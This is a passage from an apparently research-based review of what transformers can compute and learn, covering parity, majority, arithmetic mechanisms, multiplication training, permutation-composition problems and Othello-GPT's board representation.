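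Two other papers look for that explanation at finite lengths. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) measures how much of a one-layer transformer's weight space solves a task exactly at each input length. Length generalization is worse on tasks where this volume shrinks faster as strings get longer. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) links functions in which many bits interact, such as parity, to stronger curvature of the loss. Both results are consistent with the idea that a solution exists but becomes harder for training to find as the input gets longer.

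### What trained models do on majority

Majority is a useful comparison with parity because it also depends on every bit. In the textbook solution, one head attends equally to all positions to compute the proportion of 1s, and the model checks whether that proportion is above one half.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on parity and majority under the same conditions. In one experiment, four-layer models were trained and tested on strings of the same length, up to 256 bits. In another, the models were trained only on strings of 8 to 32 bits and then tested on strings of up to 256. A task counted as solved if the best run scored at least 90% on a scale where guessing scores 0. The models solved majority in both experiments. They did not solve parity in either, and could not fit even the parity examples in their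 training data. That is a failure of optimization, since a model that had memorized its training strings without learning the rule would still have got those strings right.

Transformers can learn majority without finding the textbook solution, in which each position attends equally to all others. In an informal experiment with one-layer transformers that represent each token by a single number, models trained on 11-bit strings with Adam, a common training algorithm, made no mistakes on 301-bit strings. In all of these models, each position gave more weight to positions that held the same bit. This preference was roughly the same for 0s and 1s, so the models could still tell which bit was more common.

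Altabaa and colleagues also tested five pretrained language models on parity and majority, with three solved examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off. At 128 bits, none reached the 90% threshold on either task. The failure on majority is surprising because much smaller models learn the task when trained on it alone. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a theory of language models has to account for their data and training as well as their architecture.

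### How language models add

In addition by hand, carries move from right to left one column at a time, but a circuit can compute them all at once. A carry enters a column exactly when some column to its right produces one (its digits add up to 10 or more) and every column in between passes it on (its digits add up to 9). A circuit can check all these possibilities in parallel with AND gates and combine the results with an OR gate, so addition is even in AC0.

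In 45,732 + 54,268 = 100,000, a carry from the last column passes through all the others, so changing the final 8 to a 7 changes the answer to 99,999. Such long chains are rare, because a carry passes through a column only when its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten in random decimal numbers. A method that ignores long chains would therefore usually give the right answer.

Researchers have looked inside models to find out how they add, and their accounts partly disagree. The sum 36 + 59 = 95 can illustrate each account.

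The first account uses rotations. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. The trained model placed each number at an angle on several circles, like an hour on a clock face. It then combined the two angles on each circle into the angle of their sum and gave the highest score to the number at that angle. The model's accuracy collapsed when the researchers removed the waves corresponding to these circles from its output, but not when they removed everything else.

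*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports similar circles in three pretrained language models with six to eight billion parameters, none trained specifically to add. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle of period 10 returns to its starting point after ten steps, so it represents the last digit. The vectors also contain a part that grows steadily with the number, which forms a helix when combined with a circle.

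On the circle of period 10, one step is 36 degrees. The number 36 lies at 6 × 36 = 216 degrees and 59 at 9 × 36 = 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180 degrees, or five steps, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle of period 100, one step is 3.6 degrees, and the angles 129.6 and 212.4 add up to 342 degrees, the angle of 95. Suppose the model scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the computed sum, so that a perfect match scores 1:

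| Possible answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circles with short periods separate 95 from 96, which have almost the same position on the longest circle. The longest circle separates 95 from 85. No circle separates 95 from 195, so the model needs the part of the vector that grows with the number to tell them apart.

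Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a transformer's feedforward block has no operation that multiplies two inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the helices matter by using activation patching to replace a model's own vectors with fitted helices, which preserved much of its ability to add. They did not establish how the neurons turn two helices into the helix of the sum.

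*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied individual neurons in the feedforward blocks and concluded that models add with a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron responds to a simple pattern and raises the scores of the answers that fit it. For 36 + 59, one neuron might raise the scores of numbers between 90 and 100, and another those of numbers ending in 5. No neuron computes the sum, but 95 fits both patterns and so gets the highest score. A neuron's effects do not always match its pattern. One neuron in layer 30, which the researchers classified under two patterns, one based on digits and one covering results from 4 to 6, most strongly raises the scores of "5", "005" and "05". It also raises those of 948 and 891, which fit neither pattern.

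Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) used a third method, attribution graphs, to study the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph maps how parts of the model influenced one another on a single prompt. To build one, the researchers first train a substitute for the model's feedforward blocks. The substitute consists of features, units that are each active on few inputs and often have a recognizable meaning, such as "a number that ends in 6". The researchers then run the prompt, hold the attention weights fixed, and calculate how much each active feature adds directly to the activity of each later one. The features are the points of the graph, and these contributions are its arrows. The researchers remove the weak arrows, interpret what remains, and test their interpretation by suppressing or activating features in the original model. These tests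 are an important part of the evidence because the graph describes the substitute, which does not reproduce the model perfectly.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. One combines features for the approximate size of the two numbers into an estimate of around 92. The other combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" in a feature that works like an entry in an addition table and activates "the sum ends in 5". Only one in any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5, so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to identify 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, so its description is poor evidence about the computation.

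None of the accounts of pretrained models finds the school method. In all of them, the model works out the size of the answer and its last digit in parallel. The "ends in 5" feature and the circle of period 10 both represent the last digit, while the estimate of 92 corresponds to the circle with a long period and the part that grows with the number.

The three studies disagree about how the model computes the last digit. If it adds angles, one procedure handles all pairs of digits. If it uses a table, it needs separate entries for different pairs. If it uses many overlapping rules, its errors should be most common where few rules apply. Part of the disagreement may come from the methods. Researchers who study neurons one at a time would call a neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 a heuristic, while those who look for periodic patterns would call it part of a circle. The studies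 also examined different models. Settling the question would require a full account of how the feedforward blocks combine the two numbers, which none of the studies provides.

An estimate of the sum and its last digit determine the answer only when the numbers are short. For two ten-digit numbers, they don't determine the middle digits of the sum, so the model needs the carries. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers did not learn binary addition at growing lengths, and that the pretrained models did not solve it at length 128 with reasoning switched off. The sensitivity theory does not explain this failure, because it does not classify addition as hard.

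### What training misses in multiplication

In multiplication, the middle digits cause trouble even for short numbers. To multiply 8,331 by 5,015, one can add up, for each place in the answer, all the products of two digits that belong there, and then add the carry from the place to its right:

| Place from the right | Products of digits | Sum | Carry in | Running total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
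| 1 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 4 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 6 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 7 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 8 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The answer is 41,779,965. The rightmost digits depend on few products of digits, and the leading 4 follows from the rough size of the two numbers. A middle digit depends on up to four products in its own place and, through the carry, on the products further right.

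Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained transformers with two layers and four heads per layer on 80,800 products of this size. The models wrote the answer from right to left, one digit per pass. After standard training, on examples containing only the problem and the answer, they got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. They learned the digits in places 1, 2 and 8 first and place 3 later, but never learned places 4 to 7. Longer training did not change this, and a twelve-layer model did no better.

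A second model with the same two layers got every answer right on 1,000 new problems. Its training examples at first included the partial products and running sums as written intermediate steps. After each round of training, the researchers deleted eight tokens from the start of these steps, until only the problem and the answer remained and the model had to do the steps internally. Both models had the same architecture, so expressiveness cannot explain the difference in their results.

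To compare the two models, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the problem at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. The successful model showed all the necessary dependencies, while the failed one lacked some of those for the middle digits. A probe could also read the running total for each place much more accurately from the successful model's activations. The running total is a good test because it determines both the current digit and the next carry. The earlier digits of the answer are not enough, since a written 9 could come from a total of 9, 19 or 49.

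As the successful model reads the problem, each first-layer head attends to one digit from each number, and the vector at the token being read stores information about their product. When the model writes an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the few tokens where the relevant pairs are stored. For place 3 in the example, the pair for 3×5 is stored at the token for the last 5 of 5,015, and the pairs for 3×1 and 1×0 are stored at the token for its hundreds digit. Some of the tokens the model reads from are separators, which serve as filler tokens. The pattern resembles a tree, with pairs of digits as the leaves and the answer digit as the root.

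This model represents digits on circles like those in the accounts of addition. A wave of period 2 separates even from odd digits, and a wave of period 5 arranges each group in a pentagon, so the ten digits form the corners of a prism. Six waves fit the final-layer activations with a median R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fit to the vectors for the input digits is 0.84. Six waves would capture a little over half of the variation in ten random numbers, so the evidence is much stronger for the final layer than for the input. The failed model had no visible structure of this kind.

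Bai and colleagues used training to test whether the missing running totals caused the failure, since probes and attention maps cannot prove this. They kept the standard examples without written steps but also trained the model to predict the running total from the output of the second-layer heads. The same small architecture then reached 99% accuracy and developed a similar tree. This is good evidence that standard training stops at a partial solution because nothing in the early examples rewards the model for storing the products that the middle digits need. Bai and colleagues note that the remedy is specific to multiplication, because someone has to know which intermediate quantity to train the model to predict.

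The claim that larger models do not help is less well supported, because it rests on a comparison between models with two and twelve layers. Bai and colleagues also cite a study that fine-tuned a model with two billion parameters and reached 95% accuracy. That model differed in more than size, and it is unclear which differences mattered.

A follow-up, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), argues that the distant connections arise only because people write the two numbers in a line. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells, and a 321-parameter model that repeats one local operation is enough. This is a fair point about representation, but the grid already pairs the digits correctly, which the transformer failed to learn to do. Repeating an operation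 also provides the extra sequential steps that a fixed number of layers lacks. The result shows how simple multiplication is for a suitable architecture, but it does not explain why a transformer that receives the numbers as text fails to discover the pairing.

### Expressible and learnable

Chiang and Cholak distinguish whether a network can recognize a language, whether it can do so with confidence, and whether it can learn to. For parity, the three answers can differ depending on details such as a constant in layer normalization. The TC0 theorem addresses only recognition, and transformers may still fail at tasks that it permits.

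Altabaa and colleagues measured this gap by comparing the predictions of seven theories with what transformers learned on 19 tasks, including parity, majority, addition, bracket matching and finding paths in graphs. They counted a theory as predicting that a task is easy unless the theory rules it out. TC0 permits 17 of the tasks, and small transformers learned 8 of those at growing lengths. If standard conjectures hold, TC0 rules out the other two, which both involve deciding whether a path exists in a graph, and the transformers failed at both. Across the seven theories, predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that it is easy.

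No other theory matched all 19 results. The most accurate one, which describes transformers as programs that count how many earlier positions have some property, matched 16. It wrongly rules out a task in which the model has to look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current symbol, because it leaves out attention that depends on content. Average sensitivity, the only one of the seven theories that is about learning, matched six of the nine results to which it applies. It correctly predicts that transformers learn the parity of a few fixed bits but not the parity of all of them. It missed on three tasks, including addition, that it does not classify as hard but that the transformers failed to learn.

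Expressiveness depends only on the architecture, but learnability also depends on the training procedure. The two-layer model went from 1% to 100% on multiplication without any added weights. Hahn and Rofin found a similar effect for parity. If the model writes down the parity of the string so far after each bit, every step depends on only a few symbols, and solutions remain flat even at about 300 bits. A transformer's failure on a task is therefore weak evidence that no transformer can do it, and even a complete failure under standard training may disappear when the training examples include the intermediate results.

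## Composing permutations

Parity is the simplest of a family of problems about tracking objects as they are rearranged. It has two objects, which each 1 swaps and each 0 leaves in place. Three objects have 6 possible rearrangements, or permutations, and five have 120. Together with the rule for combining them, these permutations form the groups S3 and S5. The word problem for such a group is to find the combined effect of a sequence of its permutations, of any length.

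Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that these problems matter more widely because each update to a world with finitely many states is a function from states to states, so state tracking always means composing a sequence of functions. The number of objects being permuted makes a large difference for constant-depth circuits. The S3 problem is in TC0, but the S5 problem is not unless TC0 equals NC1.

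### Why five objects are harder than three

The S3 problem reduces to counting. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) point out in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that the six permutations of three objects correspond to the six ways of placing an equilateral triangle back on its own outline. Each is a rotation by zero, one or two thirds of a turn, followed by a flip or no flip. A flip reverses the direction of all later rotations, so if a third of a turn is followed by a flip and another third of a turn, the second rotation cancels the first and only the flip remains.

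For a long sequence, a circuit counts the flips before each move to determine the sign of that move's rotation. It then adds the signed rotations, takes the remainder after dividing by three, and checks whether the total number of flips is odd. Threshold circuits can do this in constant depth.

Barrington's proof that the S5 problem is complete for NC1 turns any circuit of two-input gates into a sequence of permutations. For each gate, it constructs a sequence that has no overall effect if the gate outputs 0 and moves all five objects round in a cycle if the gate outputs 1. For an AND gate with inputs x and y, the sequence uses two cycles, α and β:

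1. If x is 1, apply α.
2. If y is 1, apply β.
3. If x is 1, undo α.
4. If y is 1, undo β.

If x is 0, only steps 2 and 4 take place, and they cancel. If y is 0, steps 1 and 3 cancel. If both inputs are 1, the steps need not cancel, because the order of α and β can affect the result. For example, let α move the objects in positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to positions 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, and let β move them to 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. Together, the four steps move the objects that started in positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to positions 3, 5, 2, 1 and 4, which is again a cycle through all five positions.

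With its positions relabelled, this sequence can therefore replace α or β in the sequence for a later gate. A NOT gate needs only one extra move, which undoes the cycle and can be merged with the move before it. Each level of gates makes the sequence at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth 10 becomes a sequence of at most 4^10 moves, or about a million. At depth c log2 n, the length is at most n^(2c), which is polynomial. Anything that solves the S5 problem can thus evaluate every circuit in NC1.

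The construction fails with three objects. The four steps contain every flip twice, so the flips cancel and leave at most a rotation. At the next level, α and β are both rotations, so their order makes no difference and the four steps always cancel. With four objects, the steps always cancel one level later. Mathematicians call a group of permutations solvable if the construction fails after some fixed number of levels. S5 is not solvable, and neither is A5, the set of 60 permutations of five objects that take an even number of swaps. A5 is the smallest group that is not solvable, and several experiments use it instead of S5.

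### Shortcuts through an automaton

The failure of one construction does not prove that solvable groups are easy. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, prove that they are easy for transformers. A transformer could simulate a finite automaton with one layer for each input symbol. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers grows more slowly than the input length T, and they look for shortcuts that do not need enormous width. They prove four main results:

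| Automaton | Layers for inputs of length T |
|---|---|
| Any finite automaton | Proportional to log T is enough |
| Solvable automaton | A number that does not depend on T is enough |
| Steps left and right along a row of cells with a wall at each end | 2 are enough |
| Non-solvable automaton, such as one that tracks the order of five objects | No fixed number is enough, unless TC0 = NC1 |

The result for solvable automata relies on a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes that an automaton can be broken into simple parts that feed into one another. The parts of a solvable automaton are counters that return to zero after a fixed number of steps and memory cells that keep the last value written to them. An attention head that weights all positions equally can count, and a head that reads from the most recent relevant position can serve as a memory cell. The method for S3 has this form, since the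 count of flips feeds into the count of rotations. The width this construction needs can grow exponentially with the number of states.

The shortcut for arbitrary automata is the pairing method. The table shows eight swaps of five objects through three rounds. It lists each permutation as the order it produces from ABCDE, and places each combined permutation in the row of the last move it covers.

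| Move | Positions swapped | Effect on ABCDE | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BACDE | | | |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | ACBDE | BCADE | | |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | ABDCE | | | |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | ABCED | ABDEC | BCDEA | |
| 5 | 1 and 3 | CBADE | | | |
| 6 | 2 and 5 | AECDB | CEADB | | |
| 7 | 1 and 4 | DBCAE | | | |
| 8 | 3 and 5 | ABEDC | DBEAC | DEBCA | EACDB |

The last round combines BCDEA, the effect of moves 1 to 4, with DEBCA, the effect of moves 5 to 8. DEBCA means that the new order takes the objects from positions 4, 5, 2, 3 and 1. Taking the objects in BCDEA in that order gives EACDB, the same result as making the eight swaps one at a time.

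The entry DEBCA describes what moves 5 to 8 do to any starting order. The objects never stand in that order during the game. The model can compute the entry without knowing the result of moves 1 to 4, so it doesn't have to work from left to right. If the model has to give the order after every move, it can also fill in the blank cells, using overlapping groups. After round 1, row 3 would hold the combined effect of moves 2 and 3. Each row would hold the effect of the last 2 moves after round 1, the last 4 after round 2, and the last 8 after round 3.

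### How many layers pairing needs

The logarithmic construction by Liu and colleagues uses different weights for each input length and leaves out the running sum that real transformers carry from layer to layer. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) remove both restrictions with a looped transformer, which repeats a block of layers so that its depth can grow with the input while its weights stay the same. For n input tokens, the model applies a block of eight layers log2 n times, rounded up, and then applies nine final layers. This is enough to solve every problem that a finite automaton can solve, including the S5 problem.

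Each run through the block performs one round of pairing. At first, every token is active. In each round, an active token finds the previous active one, looks up the product of their two permutations in a table, and stores the product. Every second active token then becomes inactive. Deciding which tokens become inactive takes up most of the block, because each token has to count the active tokens up to its own position and test whether the count is even, using a seven-layer routine for division. If the layers don't have to share weights, each can have its round number built in. The routine then shrinks to one layer, and the total is 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers.

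The same formulas show how long an input a fixed number of layers can handle. Merrill and Sabharwal state in their introduction that 32 layers, as in smaller language models, are enough for strings of length 107, and 80 layers, as in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1, for strings of up to 440,000. These figures come from solving 4 log2 n + 5 = 32 and 4 log2 n + 5 = 80 without rounding up. Since the number of rounds must be whole, the theorems support shorter lengths:

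| Construction | 32 layers | 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights in each layer, 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 | 64 | 262,144 |
| Repeated block, 8⌈log2 n⌉ + 9 | 4 | 256 |

The paper's corollary for fixed depth gives slightly lower figures than the first row, about 54 and 220,000. An 80-layer model with separate weights could still follow a shuffle through a very long document, so the correction hardly matters there. It matters a great deal for looped models, for which the theorem guarantees only a few hundred moves at the same depth.

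Suitable weights exist for these lengths, but the lengths were not measured on LLaMA and are not maximums. For example, a model could combine three permutations at a time with a table of 120³ = 1,728,000 entries, and would then need seven rounds instead of ten for 1,024 moves. But greater width cannot fully replace depth, because a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially.

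### Whether training finds the shortcuts

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* reports experiments on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols and models similar to GPT-2 with 1 to 16 layers. For every automaton, including those for A5 and S5, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences. Training used at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so the models cannot have memorized the answers. For S5, seven rounds of pairing are enough for 100 symbols. More complex groups required deeper models, as the theory suggests.

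The best run is a fair indication of what training can find, but not of how reliably it does so. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell again as training continued. Success also depended on frequent feedback. In the main experiments, the training data gave the state after every symbol. When Liu and colleagues hid more and more of these states for S5, transformers often found no good solution, while an LSTM remained accurate. On parity and bracket matching, transformers, unlike the LSTM, also lost accuracy sharply on sequences longer than those in training.

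Merrill and colleagues compared A5 with two solvable groups that also have 60 members, so that any difference in difficulty would come from the groups' structure. One was addition modulo 60. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state at every symbol, learned to compose permutations with a single layer. Transformers with a fixed number of layers did not, and neither did two state-space models, S4 and Mamba. State-space models of this type also carry a state from one symbol to the next, but they update it in a restricted way that computers can parallelize. Merrill and colleagues prove that this restriction puts these models inside TC0 as well. Transformers and state-space models also did worse than recurrent networks on easier groups, so complexity cannot be the whole explanation.

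Merrill and Sabharwal measured how depth affects the length that a trained transformer can handle. They trained models of 6 to 24 layers on A5, again with the correct product as the label at every position. Training on long sequences directly failed, so they started with sequences of two permutations and doubled the length in stages. At each depth, they took the best of several runs and recorded the last position at which accuracy was at least 95%. The results lie close to the line

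layers = 4.8 log2 n − 15.8

with an R² of 0.93. On this line, 6 layers handle about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310, and each doubling of the length takes nearly five more layers. Width helped much less. With 6 layers, doubling the width added only about seven permutations.

Merrill and Sabharwal note that 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in their construction with separate weights, and describe the trained models as perhaps slightly more wasteful. That comparison covers only the slopes. Over the range tested, the trained models needed fewer layers than the construction. For 64 permutations, the fitted line gives 13 layers and the construction uses 29, and the two lines would meet only at about 67 million tokens. The experiment is good evidence that the required depth grows logarithmically, but it does not show that the models use this construction.

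### Four possible algorithms

Li and colleagues examined the internals of trained models to find out how they compose permutations. They generated one million different sequences of 100 permutations for each of S3 and S5, used 90% of each set for training, and kept the rest for analysis. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters, to output the state after every permutation. They also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, some pretrained on text and others starting from random weights.

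They considered four algorithms that a transformer might use:

- The sequential algorithm updates the order one permutation at a time, with one layer for each.
- The parallel algorithm finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, which is possible for S3 but not, if TC0 ≠ NC1, for S5 at every length.
- The associative algorithm is the pairing method.
- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the combined permutation is even or odd, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. It then uses pairing to find the rest of the answer.

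Parity is a useful first step because it rules out half the possible orders, leaving 3 of 6 for S3 and 60 of 120 for S5. The model can find the parity by counting the odd permutations.

To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues used a form of activation patching that covers a whole stretch of tokens. They changed the first permutation in a sequence and ran the model on the altered version. At one layer, they then replaced the activations at the first t tokens with those from the original sequence, and measured how far the prediction moved back towards the original answer. If the prediction recovers, the restored activations contain information about the first permutation that the prediction still depends on.

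In the eight-move example, the first move initially affects only row 1. The final row needs this information from row 2 after the first round and from row 4 after the second, and after the third it already has the answer. The stretch that the researchers have to restore should therefore double in length with each layer. The other algorithms should leave different patterns:

| Algorithm | Stretch that must be restored | States that a probe can read at layer l |
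|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Grows by one token per layer | Those after the first l permutations |
| Parallel | Only the first token in early layers, then the whole sequence | All of them, after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Those after the first 2^l permutations |
| Parity-associative | Doubles if the change kept the parity of the answer; otherwise the whole sequence once the model has computed parity | As for associative, but parity is readable everywhere after a few layers |

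### What the trained models do

The models fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative one. Both groups appeared for S3 and for S5, and sometimes two models in different groups differed only in the order of their training data. Patching and probing always put each model in the same group.

Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential algorithm, which is not surprising because Pythia-160M has 12 layers and could follow only about 12 permutations that way. They also found no sign of the parallel algorithm, which is more informative because the S3 problem is in TC0, so a fixed number of layers could solve it at every length. The models that learned S3 used pairing, as did those that learned S5. The difference in complexity class between the two problems had no visible effect on the method, at least for sequences of 100 permutations.

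Several observations support the parity step. A simple probe can read the parity of the answer from early layers of parity-associative models, but only from the last layer of associative models, if at all. Some early attention heads in parity-associative models attend mainly to odd permutations, as they must to count them. For S3, the clearest such head gave significantly more attention to odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the closest match in an associative model. After training on S3, the final activations of parity-associative models form a triangular prism, with the three even orders at one triangular end and the three odd orders at the other.

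Patching shows that the models use this information. Li and colleagues tested cases where the original and altered sequences had answers of different parity. When they restored a stretch after the early layers, the model often recovered other features of the original answer but not its parity. By then it had already determined the parity, but was still using the earlier tokens to work out the rest.

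These models learned parity over 100 permutations, although training on parity alone usually fails. A likely reason is that the training data gave the state after every permutation, so the models could learn short sequences first. Their accuracy did spread from shorter to longer sequences during training.

Both kinds of model were accurate up to a certain length, usually close to the 100 permutations in the training sequences, and then failed abruptly. Li and colleagues measured the length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In parity-associative models, the parity of the answer stayed accurate up to a greater length than the answer itself. In associative models, both failed at the same length, which was generally greater than in parity-associative models. Li and colleagues also trained five models on the first 10, then 25, 50 and finally 100 permutations of each sequence. All five were accurate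 after training on 25, but only the two that used the associative algorithm could then handle 50 without further training.

The first of the five explanations predicts this sharp drop, since the model is correct while the input is short enough for its depth. But depth cannot be the only cause, because at one layer per round, 12 layers would be enough for 4,096 permutations. The cutoff near the training length suggests that the models learned to combine groups only up to the sizes seen in training. The parity-associative models also seem to have a weak second stage. Li and colleagues suspect that it combines the remaining information by memorized or heuristic rules, which would explain why these models generalize worse.

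### What decides which algorithm a model learns

Which algorithm a model learned depended much more on its architecture and starting weights than on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

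Li and colleagues could also influence which algorithm a model learned by training it on another task first. Models first trained to predict only the parity of the state went on to use the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. To imitate ordinary text, the researchers also generated documents from S3 permutations. Each document had its own mixture of topics, and each topic favoured certain permutations. Models first trained to predict the next token in these documents always learned the associative algorithm afterwards. Documents of uniformly random permutations had no such effect, so the statistical structure seems to matter, not just the extra training.

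Models that went on to learn the associative algorithm improved on parity and on the full answer together, and usually reached a lower loss sooner. The others learned parity across the whole sequence before they learned the exact order. Because this difference appeared early in training, Li and colleagues sorted the models in these comparisons by their errors after 10,000 training steps, without repeating the full internal analysis for each one.

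They also caution that a model that uses pairing should show the patterns in the table, but a model that uses a more complicated method might show them too. The attention patterns of the associative models, for example, look like several overlapping trees instead of the single tree in the idealized algorithm. The study concerns models trained specifically on permutations, so it leaves open whether language models use the same mechanisms to follow stories or programs in ordinary text.

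### Permutations written as code

Ordinary text rarely states the full situation after every event. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi, et al., 2026) tests a more realistic case by writing S5 sequences as interactive Python sessions. The commands rearrange the values of five variables, and occasionally a print statement reveals part of the current state. The model learns by predicting the next token, as language models normally do.

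Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer with 600 million parameters, was fine-tuned on sessions of 64 commands that permuted variables. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy fell quickly as print statements became less frequent, from one after every command to one after every four. When each command applied an arbitrary permutation, the model did not learn the task. A transformer with 280 million parameters, trained from scratch on 15,000 sessions of 8 to 64 commands, did not learn it either.

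DeltaNet, a recurrent network of the same size, learned the task in all five training runs and continued to work on longer sessions with rarer print statements. It stores its state in a matrix H, and its basic update at each token is

new H = (I − β k kᵀ) H + new information

where I is the identity matrix, β is a number and k is a vector of length 1. If β is 2, and k has 1/√2 and −1/√2 in the places for two variables and 0 elsewhere, the matrix in brackets swaps those two variables exactly. The usual version of DeltaNet limits β to at most 1 and also failed. In the successful version, a single head in layer 12 consistently set β close to 2. Limiting β in that head greatly reduced accuracy, and limiting it in any other head made no difference.

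The transformers' failure is weak evidence for a limit on depth. Sessions of 64 commands need only six rounds of pairing, and the A5 models that Merrill and Sabharwal trained handled sequences of that length. But those models were trained on 100 million sequences, with the correct answer given at every position. The results by Siems and colleagues fit better with the earlier finding that transformers struggle to learn S5 when the training data seldom reveals the state.

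Without training on the task, even a large pretrained model may fail to combine two permutations. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B short S5 sequences and instructions for the task. Without written reasoning, the model answered 3 of 100 two-permutation problems correctly and usually copied the second permutation as its answer. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it answered 96 of 100 correctly. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be chance.

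Lack of depth cannot explain this failure, because combining two permutations takes a single round. Pythia-160M, with less than a hundredth of the parameters, composed about 100 permutations in one pass after training on the task. A model may therefore have enough depth for the pairing method and still fail because its training didn't teach it to use the method, or to apply it to permutations in an unfamiliar notation.

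## Tracking board positions and program variables

Knowing the order of five objects after a thousand rearrangements is rarely useful in itself, so the S5 problem matters in practice only if ordinary tasks contain it. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies it in the shell game and in chess when the moves are recorded in certain notations. The limit on a single pass therefore applies to both. However, many games, stories and programs contain only easier updates, and models sometimes handle difficult ones by methods that work only on inputs of ordinary length.

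### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known early evidence that a transformer can track a changing situation comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc changes the colour of any straight line of opposing discs between it and another disc of the same player. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, on sequences of random legal moves such as C4 to predict legal next moves. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

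A simple probe can read the Othello board from OthelloGPT's activations. The probe classifies each square as empty, occupied by the player to move, or occupied by the opponent. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, also edited the activations along the directions learned by such probes. The model then predicted almost only moves that were legal on the edited board, so it uses this information. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found the board layout in all of them.

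Othello-GPT cannot update the board one move at a time, as a human player would, because a game has up to 60 moves and the model has 8 layers. It also cannot build the board after move 30 from the finished board after move 29, because it finishes both at about the same layer and attention only reads the output of earlier layers. Combining moves in pairs, which works for permutations, is impractical here because the combined effect of two moves depends on the discs already on the board, and the number of possible boards is enormous.

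Researchers who examined the network in 2024 concluded that it probably relies on many local rules. One neuron in the second layer responds when the last move was A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the player who just moved. This rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, because occupied squares do not guarantee a capture, and later layers correct the result. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* likewise describes the computation as a set of rules, each specifying a square, a direction and the number of discs to flip before reaching that square.

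Other neurons compute which moves are legal from the board position. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that make a move legal, and neurons in three of the later layers detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers usually changed the probability of the corresponding move by only one or two percentage points, so the prediction depends on many neurons together. The researchers could not rule out that the model also contains a single compact algorithm.

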